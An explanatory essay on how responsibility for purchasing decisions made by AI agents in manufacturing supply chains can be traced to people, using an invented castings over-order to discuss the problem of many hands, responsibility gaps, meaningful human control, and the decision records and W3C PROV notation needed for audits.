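# Tracing Human Responsibility for Autonomous AI Decisions in Manufacturing Supply Chains

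## Which supply-chain decisions do AI systems now make, and what does it mean to answer for one?

Manufacturers have begun to let AI agents act in their supply chains. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing an order, rather than only giving advice. When an action turns out badly, managers, suppliers and sometimes a court will want to know who answers for it, but often no person made the decision. Tracing responsibility means working back from the action, through the software and data that produced it, to the people and organisations behind it.

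A manufacturing supply chain is the network of firms, factories, warehouses and transport links that turns raw materials into finished goods and delivers them to customers. Running one involves making the same few decisions repeatedly. Planners forecast how much customers will order. Purchasing staff use the forecast to decide which parts to order, how many, from whom, at what price and for what date. Others decide how much of each part to keep in reserve, assign jobs to machines and shifts, and choose carriers and routes. These decisions depend on one another, so a supplier can receive a purchase order based on a bad forecast before anyone has looked at the forecast.

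The consequences of a mistake depend on the decision. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a guide for manufacturers from the American law firm Foley, describes four hypothetical failures. In the first, an agent buys too much because the demand data contain duplicates. In the second, an agent cuts reserve stock based on outdated supplier data, and the production line stops. In the third, an agent books expensive air freight because a lag in the data makes an on-time shipment look late. In the fourth, an agent reroutes temperature-sensitive goods around a bottleneck, and extreme temperatures along the new route ruin them. Three of the four failures start with bad data, so anyone looking for the cause has to examine the data as well as the AI model.

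### One reorder, made three ways

Suppose a factory uses bearings and has to decide when to buy more. In the simplest arrangement a planner sets a reorder point, $R$, and the software places an order whenever the stock on hand plus the stock already on order falls to that level:

$$R = dL + z\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

Here $d$ is the average number of bearings the factory uses in a day and $L$ is the lead time, the number of days between ordering and delivery. Their product is the number of bearings the factory uses, on average, while it waits. The rest of the formula is the safety stock, a reserve in case the factory uses more than that. In this part, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of daily use (roughly, how far a typical day strays from the average), and $z$ depends on how much risk of running out the planner will accept. With a $z$ of 1.65, the stock lasts through about 95% of waiting periods.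 If the factory uses 100 bearings a day on average, with a lead time of 16 days and a standard deviation of 30, it needs 1,600 for the wait and another 1.65 × 30 × √16 = 198 in reserve, so it reorders when stock falls to 1,798.

The formula assumes that the lead time never varies and that one day's use is independent of the next. If the supplier's lead time has a standard deviation $\sigma_L$ of two days, the safety stock becomes $z\sqrt{L\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma_L^2}$, or 385, nearly double the figure for a fixed lead time. Somebody has to notice that the supplier has become erratic and change the number.

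The reorder point determines when to buy, but not how much. A common formula for the amount is the economic order quantity, $Q = \sqrt{2DK/h}$, where $D$ is yearly demand, $K$ is the fixed cost of placing an order and $h$ is the cost of keeping one bearing for a year. With demand of 25,000 bearings a year, a cost of €50 per order and €1 a year to store each bearing, the formula gives an order of about 1,580 bearings.

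An order of this kind may go out without anyone reviewing it, and factories automated such orders long before AI agents. The human choices behind it are still easy to find. A planner picked $z$, trusted a stated lead time and decided which months of past demand to count. Anyone who doubts the order can reproduce it by putting the same numbers into the formula.

A model that makes recommendations takes over part of the planner's work. It estimates demand from sales history, season and open orders, then proposes a purchase, such as 2,300 bearings from a particular supplier by Thursday. The planner can accept, change or reject the proposal, and nothing happens until they do. Language models can advise in the same way on text that formulas can't handle. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) reports that one manufacturer ran thousands of supply contracts through such models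 and found agreed price reductions that its purchasing staff, faced with very complex documents, had not followed up. Acting on those findings saved millions of dollars.

When a model recommends an order, the human choices behind that order are the planner's acceptance and someone's earlier selection of the model and its data. The planner can no longer check the recommendation by hand so easily, and how much judgement they use in accepting it is a separate question.

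An agent carries a task through to the end. *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains rather than factories, describes the steps. One agent monitors stock and flags products that need replenishing, while another forecasts demand. An ordering agent combines their output with lead times, minimum order quantities, past prices and current stock to calculate how much of each product to order. It uses a language model to choose between suppliers based on quality history, reliability and price. It then drafts purchase orders and sends them to another agent to transmit and confirm, and at the same time to a person to review and approve. If a company removes that approval, or requires it only for large orders, the software runs the whole sequence alone: it reads the data, plans, orders, compares the supplier's confirmation with the plan and corrects the order if they differ.

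In that arrangement, no person chooses the order. People chose the goal (such as the lowest cost without a stoppage), the data the agent reads, the suppliers it may use, how much it may spend without asking, and when to switch it on. They also designed any controls around it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between language-model agents, lists the usual controls in working purchasing systems: rule-based approval layers, databases that verify costs, escalation procedures and points where a person signs off. The study leaves all of these out to test how well the models bargain without them. In a factory, people choose these controls too, but they do so weeks or months before the order, and for thousands of orders at once.

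### What companies have deployed

Foley describes agents that place purchase orders, adjust safety stock, select carriers and reroute shipments, often with little or no human approval. Foley names Walmart and the freight forwarder Flexport as companies that already use them, but the companies' own statements support a narrower claim.

In July 2025 Walmart (2025) described a system called Self-Healing Inventory, which detects excess stock and automatically redirects it to the stores that need it. The company credits it with savings of more than $55 million. Walmart separately lists its "agentic AI tools", which answer employees' questions about matters such as short deliveries and recommend next steps. The "agentic" label is therefore a poor guide to which actions go ahead without a person, which is what matters here. That December, Walmart (2025) did describe agents that make continuous "micro-decisions"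 about routes and driver assignments, but for deliveries to customers. The nearest support for Foley's claim about replenishment is a Walmart executive's remark to Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, that AI forecasting tools can adjust replenishment schedules when demand surges. The agents that Flexport (2026) announced in February 2026 audit past customs filings, help to recover tariff refunds and optimise freight containers, tasks that do not include buying parts for a factory.

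For manufacturing, the Japanese electronics company NEC offers better evidence. In December 2025 it launched a service in Japan that negotiates delivery dates and quantities with parts suppliers (NEC, 2025). The software picks out the orders that need adjusting, proposes changes to the supplier and bargains over them. NEC had tried the technology on about 1,300 parts at one of its group companies in November 2024. The software reached agreement without a purchasing employee in 95% of cases, and negotiations that used to take hours or days took about 80 seconds.

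Those are the seller's own figures, and an agreement rate measures how often two sides settled, not whether the factory needed the quantity they settled on. In April 2026 NEC (2026) described the work on its group companies' purchasing systems as pilot tests. According to FinWave Japan's *NECがSCM業務を自律実行する「NEC SCM AIエージェント」を9月販売開始* (2026), NEC put a broader supply-chain agent on sale in September 2026, covering demand forecasts and plans for production, stock and logistics, at prices from ¥18 million a year. NEC is aiming for 100 customers in five years, which suggests that it does not expect rapid adoption.

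Microsoft's supply chain for cloud hardware also includes manufacturing, with more than 200 suppliers and more than 29 factories and hubs, according to Bitiukov's *AI-Driven Supply Chain* (2026). In March 2026, Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0* reported more than 25 "AI agents and applications" in use across the company's supply chains and a goal of over 100 agents by the end of the year. The first count includes other software as well as agents, and the examples are mostly advisory. One agent runs demand simulations for data-centre rack components. Another, CargoPilot, compares routes, transport modes, costs and carbon impact, and recommends a shipment.

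Hitachi entered the same market in November 2026. クラウド Watch's *日立、見積もり比較や納期管理などをAIエージェントが支援する「調達AI（調達オペレーション業務向け）」* (2026) reports that the company wants to make supply-chain work autonomous, and that its first product helps staff compare quotes and manage delivery dates.

Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, say that most supply chains still depend on people to interpret software output and act on it across disconnected systems. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells business software, so he has little reason to understate adoption. Gieger and Metzger also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on supply-chain software with agentic features will grow from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030. For now, the actions that companies report leaving to software are mostly narrow and frequent,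 such as moving a delivery date, changing a quantity or redirecting stock. For bigger decisions, the software tends to make a recommendation to a person. Software agents can readily place purchase orders on their own, but this use is less well documented than Foley's account implies.

### The parties behind an agent's order

Behind even a small automated order stand several parties, each with choices of its own.

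| Party | Who it is | A choice that belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | The named person who answers for a class of decisions that an agent makes | Whether the agent may buy from a new supplier |
| Deployer | The company that uses the AI system in its operations, usually the manufacturer | Whether to use an agent at all, and who supervises it |
| Integrator | The firm or team that connects the system to the manufacturer's data and software and sets its limits | Which stock records the agent reads |
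| Software provider | The company that develops the purchasing or planning system and supplies it under its own name | What the system displays and what it stores |
| Model provider | The company that develops the AI model inside that system and supplies it under its own name | When to replace one version of the model with another |
| Data supplier | Whoever provides the figures that the agent reads, inside the company or outside it | How to check figures before passing them on |

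One firm can fill several of these roles. NEC is both software provider and model provider, because it sells its supply-chain agent and also developed cotomi, one of the AI models inside it. The deployer in the 2024 trial also belonged to the NEC group. Responsibility is much harder to trace for a mid-sized manufacturer that buys its software, integration work and demand data from different firms. Foley observes that when an agent's decision goes wrong, the manufacturer has to work out whether the problem began in the model's logic, the data, the configuration or a lack of oversight, and that the vendor, the IT team, the data providers and the integrator may all be involved.

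The integrator is easy to overlook because the work looks like routine technical setup. In *Trustworthy, responsible and ethical artificial intelligence in manufacturing and supply chains*, Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2025) describe two usual ways of bringing AI into a factory. Either manufacturing engineers teach themselves AI as the need arises, or an AI team with little manufacturing background does the work. The researchers think neither group can confidently meet the requirements for trustworthy AI. They list poor practices that result, including unfair bias in choosing suppliers and models that nobody retrains. Their cases come from expert knowledge and industry experience, so they show what can happen but not how often.

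Naming a decision owner is meant to make clear who answers for a decision. This works only if exactly one party holds the responsibility and knows it. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, uses a short list of ways assignments fail: nobody holds the responsibility, two parties hold it, or nobody has told the holder.

### Four senses of "responsible"

A manager who asks "who is responsible for this order?" could mean several things, and the answer may be a different person for each. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these meanings using a scheme taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It starts with the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and distinguishes the senses in which it can be true. Four of these senses matter most for orders placed by an AI agent.

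Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. Porter and colleagues test for it with the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") condition, which counts something as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. Suppose a production line stops because a valve and a seal are both missing, and either shortage alone would have stopped it. Each supplier can truthfully object that the line would have stopped anyway. Under the NESS condition, both shortages are causes, because each was enough to stop the line when combined with the line's need for that part. A shortage can be a cause even if the supplier did nothing wrong, for example if a flood closed the valve plant.

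Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences. A purchasing manager owes the finance director an account of a large air-freight bill even if a colleague booked the flight, and even if booking it was sensible. A good explanation may end the matter. Porter and colleagues use the word in a sense closer to blame. In their scheme, a person is morally accountable when he or she deserves resentment, punishment or a demand for an apology.

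On their account, a person is morally to blame for an outcome only if that person helped cause it, had a practical chance to do otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others can reasonably expect. A buyer who knows that a supplier has forged its safety certificates, but orders from it anyway to meet a cost target, meets all four conditions, while a buyer deceived by a forgery that would have fooled anyone does not.

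Liability is the legal duty to pay for a loss. If a forklift driver carelessly damages a supplier's lorry, the driver's employer has to pay for the repair even though no manager did anything wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It is somewhat hard to fit into the scheme, because Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* notes that one can be held vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The two positions are compatible if one party can be liable for harm that another caused, as the employer is for the driver's damage.

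An AI agent fits only part of this scheme. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but they say it cannot have moral or legal duties, or bear blame or liability. They point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and they believe it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They present this as a working assumption that most lawyers and philosophers share. If they are right, an inquiry into an agent's order can identify the agent as a cause but cannot stop there. Whether it will always find a responsible person is disputed.

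### The castings order

The following case is invented.

A pump maker uses an AI agent to buy castings, the rough metal parts from which it machines pump housings. The company needs 4,000 castings at €20 each. The data feed that reports demand to the agent counts one customer order twice, so the agent buys 8,000.

The agent splits the purchase into four €40,000 orders of 2,000 castings each, for a total of €160,000. It must ask a person to approve anything above its authority limit of €50,000, but the integrator applied that limit to each order rather than to the total, so none of the four goes to a person. A planner at the pump maker receives a 300-line daily summary of the agent's activity but does not open it.

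The pump maker has no use for 4,000 of the castings. They cost it €80,000 and fetch €20,000 on resale, which leaves a loss of €60,000.

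## Why does responsibility spread until nobody answers, and is there a real gap?

Several people contributed to the pump maker's €60,000 loss, and each can blame someone else. Whoever runs the demand feed can say that a spending limit exists to catch bad orders. The integrator can say that the limit worked as configured and the figures were wrong. The planner can say that nobody has time to read a 300-line summary every day. All three are partly right, so a director who asks who is responsible for the castings may not get a name.

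In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to examine each person's contribution and excuses separately. He rejected putting all the responsibility on the person at the top, who often could not have known or controlled what happened below. He also rejected putting it on the organisation as a whole, because that treats the official who objected to a policy like the one who pushed it through.

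In the castings order, the three failures contributed in different ways. If the feed had counted the customer order once, the agent would have bought 4,000 castings and the company would have lost nothing. A limit on the total would only have sent the purchase to a person, who might have approved it anyway, since even the correct quantity costs €80,000. If the planner had opened the summary, they might or might not have noticed the error among its 300 lines. Investigators who look for a single cause will tend to stop at the feed, because only a correction there was certain to prevent the loss. They will then miss the two checks meant to catch a bad order, whatever its cause.

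### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and added three more barriers to accountability. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, on which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applied her argument to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). On their reading, each barrier obscures something that an inquiry has to establish before it can blame anyone.

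The causes of a harm are harder to see when many people have worked on a system. No single person at a software company makes every decision about a product. Engineers write separate modules and add code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them run on hardware that can also fail. In the castings order, the trouble lies in how the programs depend on each other, since the feed passes a figure to the agent, which turns it into purchase orders. Machine learning involves even more people, because a company can build on a model that another company has trained, which is already the work of many people, from those who chose the data to those who picked the final version. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm through these stages as a solvable technical problem.

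Calling an error a "bug" obscures who is at fault, because it treats errors as what Nissenbaum calls "natural hazards of any substantial system", which are nobody's fault. The pump maker's IT staff could describe the double count this way, but it would be a poor excuse, since checking a feed for repeated order numbers is easy and routine. And once good debugging tools exist, an error that used to look unavoidable looks careless.

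Machine learning makes the excuse easier to use because its errors are partly statistical. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is right 94% of the time. Its developers can present any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected errors, even though people chose the model and the acceptable error rate. If a patient rejects that answer, the developers can call the mistake a bug, and if the patient rejects that too, they can go back to the error rate. A company that sells purchasing agents could use the same excuses for a bad order.

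Blaming the computer obscures the people involved. "The AI ordered 8,000 castings" is causally true, but Nissenbaum compares this kind of blame to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Whatever produced the four orders, the integrator had applied the limit to each order rather than to the total. Saying that the agent split the purchase to get under the limit makes it sound like a buyer dodging the rules. Companies can also blame the nearest user, in this case most obviously the planner.

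The last barrier is ownership without liability, which can let a company be at fault without having to answer for it. Nissenbaum observed that software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while using licences to deny responsibility for what the products did. If the pump maker's software came with such a licence, the pump maker may have to bear the whole €60,000 even if the provider was partly at fault, depending on how far the law upholds that denial.

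### Systems that no firm sees whole

Thompson's officials worked for the same government, but the people behind an AI agent often work for different companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes AI systems as chains of services, in which one firm's software sends data to another's and gets a result back. Even a home thermostat may depend on a national weather service, which depends on thermometers that other people own. Usually no single firm controls the whole chain. The chain can also change from one use to the next, because one service's result may determine where the data go. The full list of participants may become clear only after the event.

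Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a firm can see its accountability horizon. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but little beyond that. The pump maker knows its integrator and the provider of its purchasing software. It may know which AI model the software uses, but probably not who labelled the training data. The model's provider, in turn, may not know that anyone is using its model to buy castings. To assess a risk properly, somebody needs to know both how the provider built the model and how the customer uses it, and in many chains nobody does.

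Large providers have little reason to change this. According to Cobbe and colleagues, these providers write service agreements that let them alter or withdraw a service at will, while disclaiming responsibility for the consequences of its use. Customers who bought software on disk in the 1990s could at least keep the version they had tested.

Some of the missing knowledge doesn't matter, though. Cobbe and colleagues accept that many firms in a chain provide supporting services with no real effect on the outcome. Here, the company that owns the servers had nothing to do with the number of castings. The faulty feed, the limit and the unread summary all lie within a step or two of the pump maker, so the accountability horizon explains little of this loss. It is hard to say how often it explains more. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have so far documented the relationships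 between organisations in these chains in little detail.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, look at the chain from the far end, where a company such as a bank has to answer to a regulator for what its AI does. They give three reasons why that company may not know the risks it is supposed to manage:

- Its suppliers know of a risk but do not pass the knowledge on, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality.
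- A supplier has created a risk without realising it.
- The risk comes from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, so it may not appear until the company puts the system to use.

The castings order is a good example of a risk from interaction. The agent can buy 8,000 castings without asking only when the feed doubles the figure and the limit applies to each order rather than to the total. With a correct feed, the agent buys the 4,000 that the company needs, and a limit on the total would send the doubled figure to a person before the company spends any money. Someone who tested the per-order limit on correct data would have seen the right quantity arrive and might not have looked further.

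Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would also have regulators consider what each of its suppliers contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

Manufacturers can face the same problem on the factory floor. In one of the 22 illustrative cases in the survey by Brintrup and colleagues, a company buys autonomous cleaning robots for its warehouse as a service. To save time, the provider reuses what similar robots learned elsewhere, then observes the warehouse for a time to check that this will work. The pilot seems successful. Then the cleaning materials change, a robot takes a shortcut through an area where a chemical process is under way, and a fire breaks out. The provider presumably knew how it had trained the robots, and the warehouse company knew its own chemicals, but neither seems to have considered the two together.

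In another case, attackers feed false data to a camera system that counts unfinished goods. The factory notices only after its inventory software has ordered items that were already in stock. The attackers are plainly to blame, but the factory still has to work out who should have secured the cameras and why nobody checked the count before the orders went out.

Sometimes hardly anyone is at fault. One company's software marked goods due on a Friday as three days late. Its analysts found that the goods had arrived on time, but the warehouse had fewer workers on Fridays and often logged deliveries on Monday. If the analysts had not checked, the company would have rated punctual suppliers as poor, and a supplier that lost business would have struggled to find out why.

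All three cases rest on experience, not measurement, and Brintrup and colleagues found no current statistics on how much of manufacturers' AI is bought as a service and how much is built in-house. They warn that outsourcing may tempt companies to try to shift responsibility elsewhere, and may leave it "dispersed and perhaps untraceable". They cite some evidence from outside their cases, a 2020 interview study by Kumar and colleagues. The security analysts in that study either left the protection of machine-learning systems to the firm that sold the service or wrongly assumed that common software platforms were secure against manipulation.

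Even so, a patient inquiry into most of these cases would find people who contributed to the outcome by acting or failing to act. Some philosophers have a deeper worry, that in other cases even a perfect inquiry would find no such person.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, although a machine's decision brought it about. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will produce such harms. The argument runs as follows:

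1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They have to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer's instructions tell the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for it while it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it does not. People who burn down their house with a candle have themselves to blame, unless the candle exploded.
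3. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour in response to its surroundings. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation, and some mistakes are unavoidable because the machine learns by trial and error.
4. Supervision often cannot make up for this. The machine may work too fast, it may have information that the supervisor lacks, or a supervisor may cost too much.
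5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to take responsibility.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Whether a responsibility gap exists does not depend on this claim, but the claim rules out avoiding a gap by going back to simpler machines.

One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost to the company. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest average wait, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular delay.

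The third premise needs adjusting for today's agents. Many agents built on language models do not keep training while they work. They are hard to predict because the user sets the goal and the agent works out the means, which Reed and colleagues call solution autonomy.

The castings order is a poor example of the gap that Matthias describes. An agent that reads a demand for 8,000 castings can be expected to buy 8,000. Anyone who thought about a limit on single orders could have predicted that several orders might together exceed it. Two faults in the setup and one unread report explain the loss, and people could have dealt with all three by taking ordinary care.

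Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the argument covers only one of four gaps, which they call the culpability gap. It opens when people cause avoidable harm, such as a car crash, but have a legitimate excuse because no individual could have predicted or prevented it. In their view, bureaucracies and large companies produced this gap long before machine learning, by dividing actions among many people, and AI adds unpredictable and opaque behaviour.

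A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their own actions to each other. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because the software behind it is opaque. A buyer at the pump maker faces the same gap if they cannot tell a colleague why four orders went out instead of one. Such explanations need not lead to blame. The public accountability gap concerns officials who owe the public an explanation but rely on systems run by outside experts, whose work is harder to scrutinise, so it hardly arises for a private company buying castings.

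The active responsibility gap exists before anything has gone wrong. People who design or use AI may not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or they may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of engineers and managers who look only at the technical benefits. This gap fits the castings order best of the four. An integrator who sees the limit as one more setting to fill in, or a planner who sees the daily summary as clutter, fails in a duty without noticing.

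Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also explain why gaps in blame matter. People who can always find a legitimate excuse have less reason to be careful, and their victims are less likely to receive compensation. Citing the philosopher John Danaher, they add that people who want someone to blame may settle on a scapegoat.

### The decision to deploy

Several philosophers deny that AI creates a special responsibility gap. Their best argument is that a company that deploys an unpredictable machine knows, or ought to know, that it is unpredictable. The company expected to profit, and it could have set tighter limits or used something else. If the machine then does harm, the company cannot excuse itself by saying it did not foresee the details.

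In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts unwarranted harm, and argues that people can be responsible because they are in command. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new technology. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why anybody should be concerned.

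The argument is convincing in the pump maker's case. Buying too much is one of the most familiar purchasing mistakes, with or without AI, so whoever switched the agent on could foresee that kind of mistake, even if they couldn't predict the date or the quantity.

Defenders of the gap reply that this shows only that someone is responsible for deploying the machine, which does not always make that person responsible for the particular harm. Matthias had already noted in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might have to answer for selling lifts of that type without proper warnings, but that this is different from answering for the executive's half-hour wait. Suppose two factories deploy the same agent with the same care, and only one suffers a loss. If each answers only for its decision to deploy, both answer for the same thing and nobody answers for the loss.

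Sceptics can say that people deal with ordinary risks in this way all the time. If two drivers read messages at the wheel and one hits a cyclist, that driver answers for the injury. But both drivers were careless. A company that has tested its agent thoroughly, capped the agent's spending and watched its orders has taken a reasonable risk, so it is much harder to say that anyone there deserves blame when something goes wrong that nobody imagined. Reed and colleagues argue similarly that the law could treat an AI system like a human agent or a tool that the company chose, but that legal responsibility for agents and tools depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the company took.

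Much of the dispute over responsibility gaps is about how specific the foresight has to be. If it is enough to foresee the general kind of harm, gaps will be rare in purchasing, where everyone knows that an order can be too big, too late or too expensive. If someone must have been able to foresee roughly how the harm came about, gaps will be common. The general standard seems better for commercial losses, because the specific one would give the best excuse to the company that understood its software least. But the general standard is less helpful when an agent causes a new kind of harm.

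The sceptics' argument also addresses the other gaps less well. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that settling who is to blame does not ensure that anyone can explain the decision or recognises a duty to prevent another like it. Nor does it solve the problem of many hands. The company chose to deploy the agent, but within the company one manager may have signed the contract, another set the goal and a third accepted the integrator's work.

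### Tracing the order to one person

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for more than nominal human control, which a company can check before anything goes wrong. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons of the people it serves. An agent that keeps buying castings when the company has every reason to stop does not meet it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

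People already use tracing when they judge a drunk driver. The driver may have had very little control over the car at the moment of the crash, but people still hold the driver responsible because they trace the crash back to a choice the driver made while sober and able to see where it might lead. The tracing condition requires a similar earlier point for a machine, when somebody put it to work knowing what it could do and who would have to answer for it.

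In the castings order, the integrator probably meets the half of the condition that concerns the system, because whoever applied the limit to each order separately could have seen that several orders might add up to more than €50,000. But the integrator probably did not expect to answer for an oversized purchase, especially if it was an outside firm whose job ended when the system went live.

The planner may have known that watching the agent was part of the job, but a list of completed orders shows little of what an agent can do next. A manager who approved the agent would surely have accepted responsibility for purchasing, but may have believed that the agent could never spend more than €50,000 on castings without asking.

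If so, the castings order fails the test, because people at the pump maker and its integrator together had all the understanding that the condition requires, but no one person had both halves. If being "in a position to understand" counts for a lot, however, the order passes and the manager answers for it. The manager could have asked the integrator how the limit worked, and the answer would have revealed the problem.

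However, the generous reading makes the condition almost useless, because nearly every company has somebody who could have asked. A stricter reading would require that one named person has been told how the limit works and has agreed to answer for the agent's orders. Meeting it would take perhaps an hour of two people's time at the pump maker.

Even the strict reading cannot require that person to understand how a language model works internally, because nobody at a pump maker will, and the model's own developers often cannot explain a particular output. A manager needed to know only two things to see the danger in the castings order: the agent relied on a single demand feed, and the limit applied to each order separately.

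## What must be recorded so that a decision can be traced to a person?

An investigator at the pump maker starts with four purchase orders for 2,000 castings each. The doubled demand figure and the per-order limit explain the loss, but neither appears on the orders. To trace the orders to the people responsible, the investigator needs a decision record, which stores the inputs, versions, permissions, actions and approvals for one automated decision.

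Any purchasing software records an order's supplier, quantity, price and time. The agent creates the order through a tool call, which is a request that makes another program do something. A stored tool call contains the values the agent sent and the reply it received, so an investigator can tell whether the agent asked for 2,000 castings or the purchasing software changed the number.

The tool call belongs to a run, which is everything an agent does between a trigger and the end of its task. A run number links four orders that would otherwise look like separate purchases. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for auditing failed runs, describes each step of a run by its position, the actor that performed it, the text or tool interaction it contains, and metadata such as the type of record. Position matters because later steps copy earlier errors. The doubled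 demand passes from the feed into the agent's plan and then into the orders, so an investigator who finds only a later copy will blame the wrong component.

The record must show what people chose before the run. It must include the versions of the AI model and of the prompt (the standing written instructions that the model receives), because either may change before anyone investigates. It must also include the input data as the agent read them, their provenance (the documented history of where they came from), the permission in force at the time, and the name of the person who granted it.

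Finally, the record must include approval requests and the responses to them. An empty approval field could mean that the rules required no approval, that the software failed to request it, or that somebody approved the order but the software failed to save the response, so the record must also include the result of the limit check.

*Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?* (Kuntz, 2026) gives manufacturers a shorter list: the instructions, the tools, the data and logic, and the outcome of each action, plus a named owner for each agent. Kuntz works for Augmentir, which sells such agents, so the list at least shows what one vendor thinks is practical.

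Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that existing records track the failures of single components and are too coarse to assign responsibility when several fail together. They would add a list that matches every component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. Without this list, a trace can end at "demand feed, version 3" instead of at a person. They would also keep evidence of what each party knew, or should have known, at the time. If the integrator had emailed the purchasing manager to explain that the limit applied to each order, that email would be important evidence, but no log of the agent's steps would contain it.

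### A record for the castings order

A short decision record for the castings order might look like this, with invented details where the case leaves them open.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Orders | Four, each for 2,000 castings at €20, or €40,000 |
| Tool calls | "Create purchase order", sent four times from 06:02; all accepted |
| Run | No. 731, started by the 06:00 demand update; total €160,000 |
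| Model and prompt | Model version 4.1; prompt version 12 |
| Demand data read | Customer order 5518: 4,000 castings; customer order 5518: 4,000 castings; total 8,000 |
| Source of the data | Demand feed, copy saved at 06:00; name of the person who maintains the feed |
| Permission in force | Buy castings without asking, up to €50,000; applies to: each order |
| Permission granted by | Purchasing manager (signature); integrator's engineer entered the setting |
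| Limit checks | €40,000 against €50,000, four times; passed each time |
| Approvals | None requested, none given |
| Notice to staff | Planner's daily summary, 300 lines; not opened |

The demand data show that the feed was faulty, because the same customer order number appears on two lines. A record of only the 8,000 total would hide the fault, so the software has to store the individual lines that make up the total.

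The words "applies to: each order" show the problem with the limit, especially next to the run total of €160,000. A less detailed record might contain only "limit €50,000: passed" four times, and an investigator would reasonably conclude that the control had worked.

The purchasing manager signed the limit, but how much the signature proves depends on the text the manager signed. If the text included the words "each order", the manager had the chance to see how the limit worked and accepted it anyway. If it gave only the sum, and the engineer later chose how to apply it, the manager authorised a €50,000 limit but not the gap in it. The record should therefore include the exact text the person signed, as well as their name and the date.

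### Describing the links

The entries in such a record come from several programs, often at different firms, so the programs need a common way to describe how one thing led to another. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for this called PROV. W3C's *The PROV Namespace* defines the model's three basic terms. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing, such as a purchase order or a data file. An activity, such as a run, takes place over time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears "some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

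In PROV's notation, slightly simplified, part of the castings order looks like this:

```
wasGeneratedBy(order_1, run_731)
used(run_731, demand_file)
wasDerivedFrom(demand_file, customer_order_5518)
wasAssociatedWith(run_731, purchasing_agent, prompt_12)
actedOnBehalfOf(purchasing_agent, purchasing_manager, run_731)
```

The run produced the order and used the demand file, which derives from a customer order. The purchasing agent carried out the run on behalf of the purchasing manager, with the prompt as its plan.

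The last line matters most for tracing an order to a person. Under W3C's definition, whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome, but the definition does not specify how much or what kind. PROV also allows software to bear responsibility, whereas Porter and colleagues deny that an AI system can bear blame or liability, so "responsibility" in PROV cannot mean either of those. PROV is only a vocabulary, so it does not prevent false statements. However, a company can group its statements into a "bundle" and record who wrote them, which helps when somebody disputes the account.

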